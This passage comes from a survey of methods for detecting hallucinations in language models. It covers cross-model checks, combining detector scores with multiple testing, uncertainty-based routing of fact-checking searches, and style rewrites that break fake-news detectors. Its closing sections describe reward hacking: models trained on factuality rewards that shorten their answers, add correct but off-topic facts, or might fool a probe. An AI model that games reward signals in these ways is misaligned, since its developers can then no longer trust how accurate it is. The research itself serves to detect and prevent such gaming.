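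Checking every question with Llama 3 70B as the second model raised the AUROC by about 0.1 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. Keeping 95% of that gain required using the second model on 72 to 86.5% of the questions, and keeping 70% required using it on 39.5 to 48.5%. These savings are modest, although Xue and colleagues describe the added computation as very low. The savings are probably limited partly because the procedure accepts answers that the first model gives consistently. The second model is therefore never used on errors that the first model always repeats, even though it might have caught them.

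Averaging a model's disagreement with itself and its disagreement with a second model can catch a false answer that the first model keeps repeating. If the first model always gives the same false answer and the second nearly always contradicts it, the two scores might be 0 and 0.9. With equal weights, the average is 0.45, which could be high enough to flag the answer. Xue and colleagues found that a weighted average with well-chosen weights did almost as well as a neural network trained on all the comparisons, though it requires running both models on every question.

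A classifier can learn the weights if there are enough labelled answers to train it. HALT-RAG does this with two entailment models and several word-overlap features. Adding more scores helps little if they use similar evidence. When Goswami and Kurra removed one of the two entailment models, F1 on summaries fell only from 0.768 to 0.750. A trained combination can also learn the surface artefacts of its training set, so it needs the same validation as any other trained detector.

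### Multiple hypothesis testing

Suppose a user has four scores and sets a threshold for each that flags 10% of true answers. Flagging an answer when any score exceeds its threshold would flag more than 10% of true answers. If the scores were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34%.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapted a statistical procedure that controls the combined rate. It needs a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly, and works as follows:

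1. Compute every score for the new question and for each calibration question.
2. Turn each score into a *p*-value, which is roughly the share of calibration questions with a score at least as high. With *N* calibration questions, *k* of which score at least as high, it is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *N*).
3. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
4. Compare each with its own threshold, and flag the question if any *p*-value is at or below its threshold.

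For *K* scores and a target false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold for the *j*th smallest *p*-value is

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)}\cdot\frac{j}{K}$$

The small constant *ε* allows for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, a target of 10% and *ε* close to zero, the thresholds are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. If the *p*-values are 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.40, the smallest is above 0.012, but the second smallest is below 0.024. The procedure therefore flags the question because two scores are fairly unusual, just as it would if one score were extreme.

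If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays at or below *α* with a chosen high probability, even if the scores depend on one another. This assumes that new questions the model answers correctly resemble those in the calibration set. The guarantee does not cover how many false answers the procedure catches.

Li and colleagues combined four scores based on 20 sampled answers and tested them on four models and two question sets. The table shows the share of hallucinations that each method caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

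| Score | Average of the eight tests | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity (shared word sequences) | 53.0% | 29.6–72.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 67.2% | 51–87% |
| Alpha semantic entropy (a different way of grouping answers) | 75.4% | 56–90% |
| Spectral eigenvalue (graded similarity between answers) | 75.4% | 61–89% |
| All four combined | 76.1% | 57–91% |

The combination beat the best single scores by less than one point on average. Its main benefit is that it protects against picking a bad score, such as lexical similarity, for a new task. The experiments don't test the guarantee itself, because Li and colleagues found 1,000 calibration questions too few for strong theoretical results and adjusted the thresholds to reach 10% false alarms.

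The labels also make the task easier. A question counted as correctly answered only if at least 18 of the 20 samples passed a ROUGE-L test against the reference. Questions with widely varying answers were therefore almost certain to count as hallucinations, and all four scores measure variation. Combining the scores can't catch errors that the model repeats, because all four miss them.

### Using uncertainty to decide what to search for

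Searching for every claim is slow and expensive, so several recent systems search only when a model is uncertain. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PCC. A language model first labels a claim true or false, and PCC measures the model's certainty mainly as the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". The model then generates two explanations of the claim, one assuming it is true and one assuming it is false, and an entailment model checks whether they contradict each other. If the model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, both explanations of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" should mention Canberra.

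PCC accepts the model's verdict without a search if certainty and consistency are both high. If both are low, it runs a long search in several rounds. If only one is high, it writes a narrower query about the point in dispute or the missing information.

With GPT-4o, PCC had a higher F1 than four other checkers on both true and false claims in all three test sets. On false claims in HoVER, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.68 for SAFE and 0.66 for FIRE, which relies on the model's stated confidence. Results with the smaller GPT-4o-mini were mixed. Narrow queries scored higher than the long search on all three sets when certainty was high but consistency was low (0.67 against 0.55 on FELM, for example). When certainty was low but consistency was high, they scored higher on two sets and lower on the third.

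These F1 scores show that the routing can work, but not how many searches it saves. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) makes a more direct comparison on question answering, using the same number of retrievals for each method. A model's stated confidence chose which questions needed retrieved documents better than random selection did, although the confidence was poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) searches the web only when the evidence at hand is insufficient, and reports a gain of 6.0 F1 points on biomedical claims. That gain comes from splitting claims and adding a search, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of using uncertainty.

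Scores that take little compute can also select whole answers for closer checking. On FRANK, a collection of summaries with labelled errors, *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* sent only 10% of inputs to a detector that needs more compute, and kept most of that detector's accuracy.

The evidence suggests that model uncertainty is useful for choosing which claims to search for when the number of searches is limited. But these systems accept a false claim without searching if the model is confident about it. Also searching for a random sample of the confident claims would show how often that happens.

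### When writers or models adapt

A detector can become less accurate when people or models change their writing in response to it. Style scores are especially vulnerable because rewording an answer can change its score without changing whether its claims are true. "You may develop arthritis" and "Arthritis is one condition that you may develop as a result" make much the same false claim, but the second is more than twice as long. A good source check should produce the same result for both.

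The best experimental evidence comes from tests on fake news. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on articles that Wu, Guo and Hooi had rewritten with a language model for *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023). The fake stories imitated CNN or *The New York Times*, and the real ones imitated the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*.

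The models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level. In the worst case for Llama 3 8B on one collection, it fell from 86.9% to 37.1%, well below chance, while the model's confidence stayed high. A neutral rewrite lowered accuracy only slightly, but a sensational or emotional one cut it to between 58% and 83% of its original level. Singh and colleagues caution that the rewritten articles may simply have been unfamiliar to the models, which could have lowered their accuracy on any task. The labels are also correct only if GPT-3.5 kept the facts intact when it rewrote the articles.

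Comparable experiments on hallucination detectors are hard to find. The matched-pair argument shows that a style-only detector must be vulnerable in principle, but not how much accuracy it would lose if answers were rewritten in ordinary ways.

Models can adapt to factuality scores during training. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for the share of supported claims led to shorter, less detailed answers, because an answer with one correct fact scores as well as an answer with fifty. When detail was rewarded too, a model could still score well by adding correct facts that were off topic. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

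The researchers' solution was to reward accuracy, detail and relevance together. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims are supported, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,r$$

where *r* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one by a reference model and 0 otherwise, and *λ* and *μ* set the weights. Across six question sets, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. However, Chen and colleagues trained with a faster version of VeriScore and measured the result with the original. Some of the improvement could therefore come from claims that VeriScore wrongly accepts.

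*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to find invented names and to reward a model for correcting or retracting them. A model trained this way might learn to produce activations that the probe scores well without becoming more accurate. A developer can check for this by having people label answers from before and after training, then comparing the probe's accuracy on the two sets.
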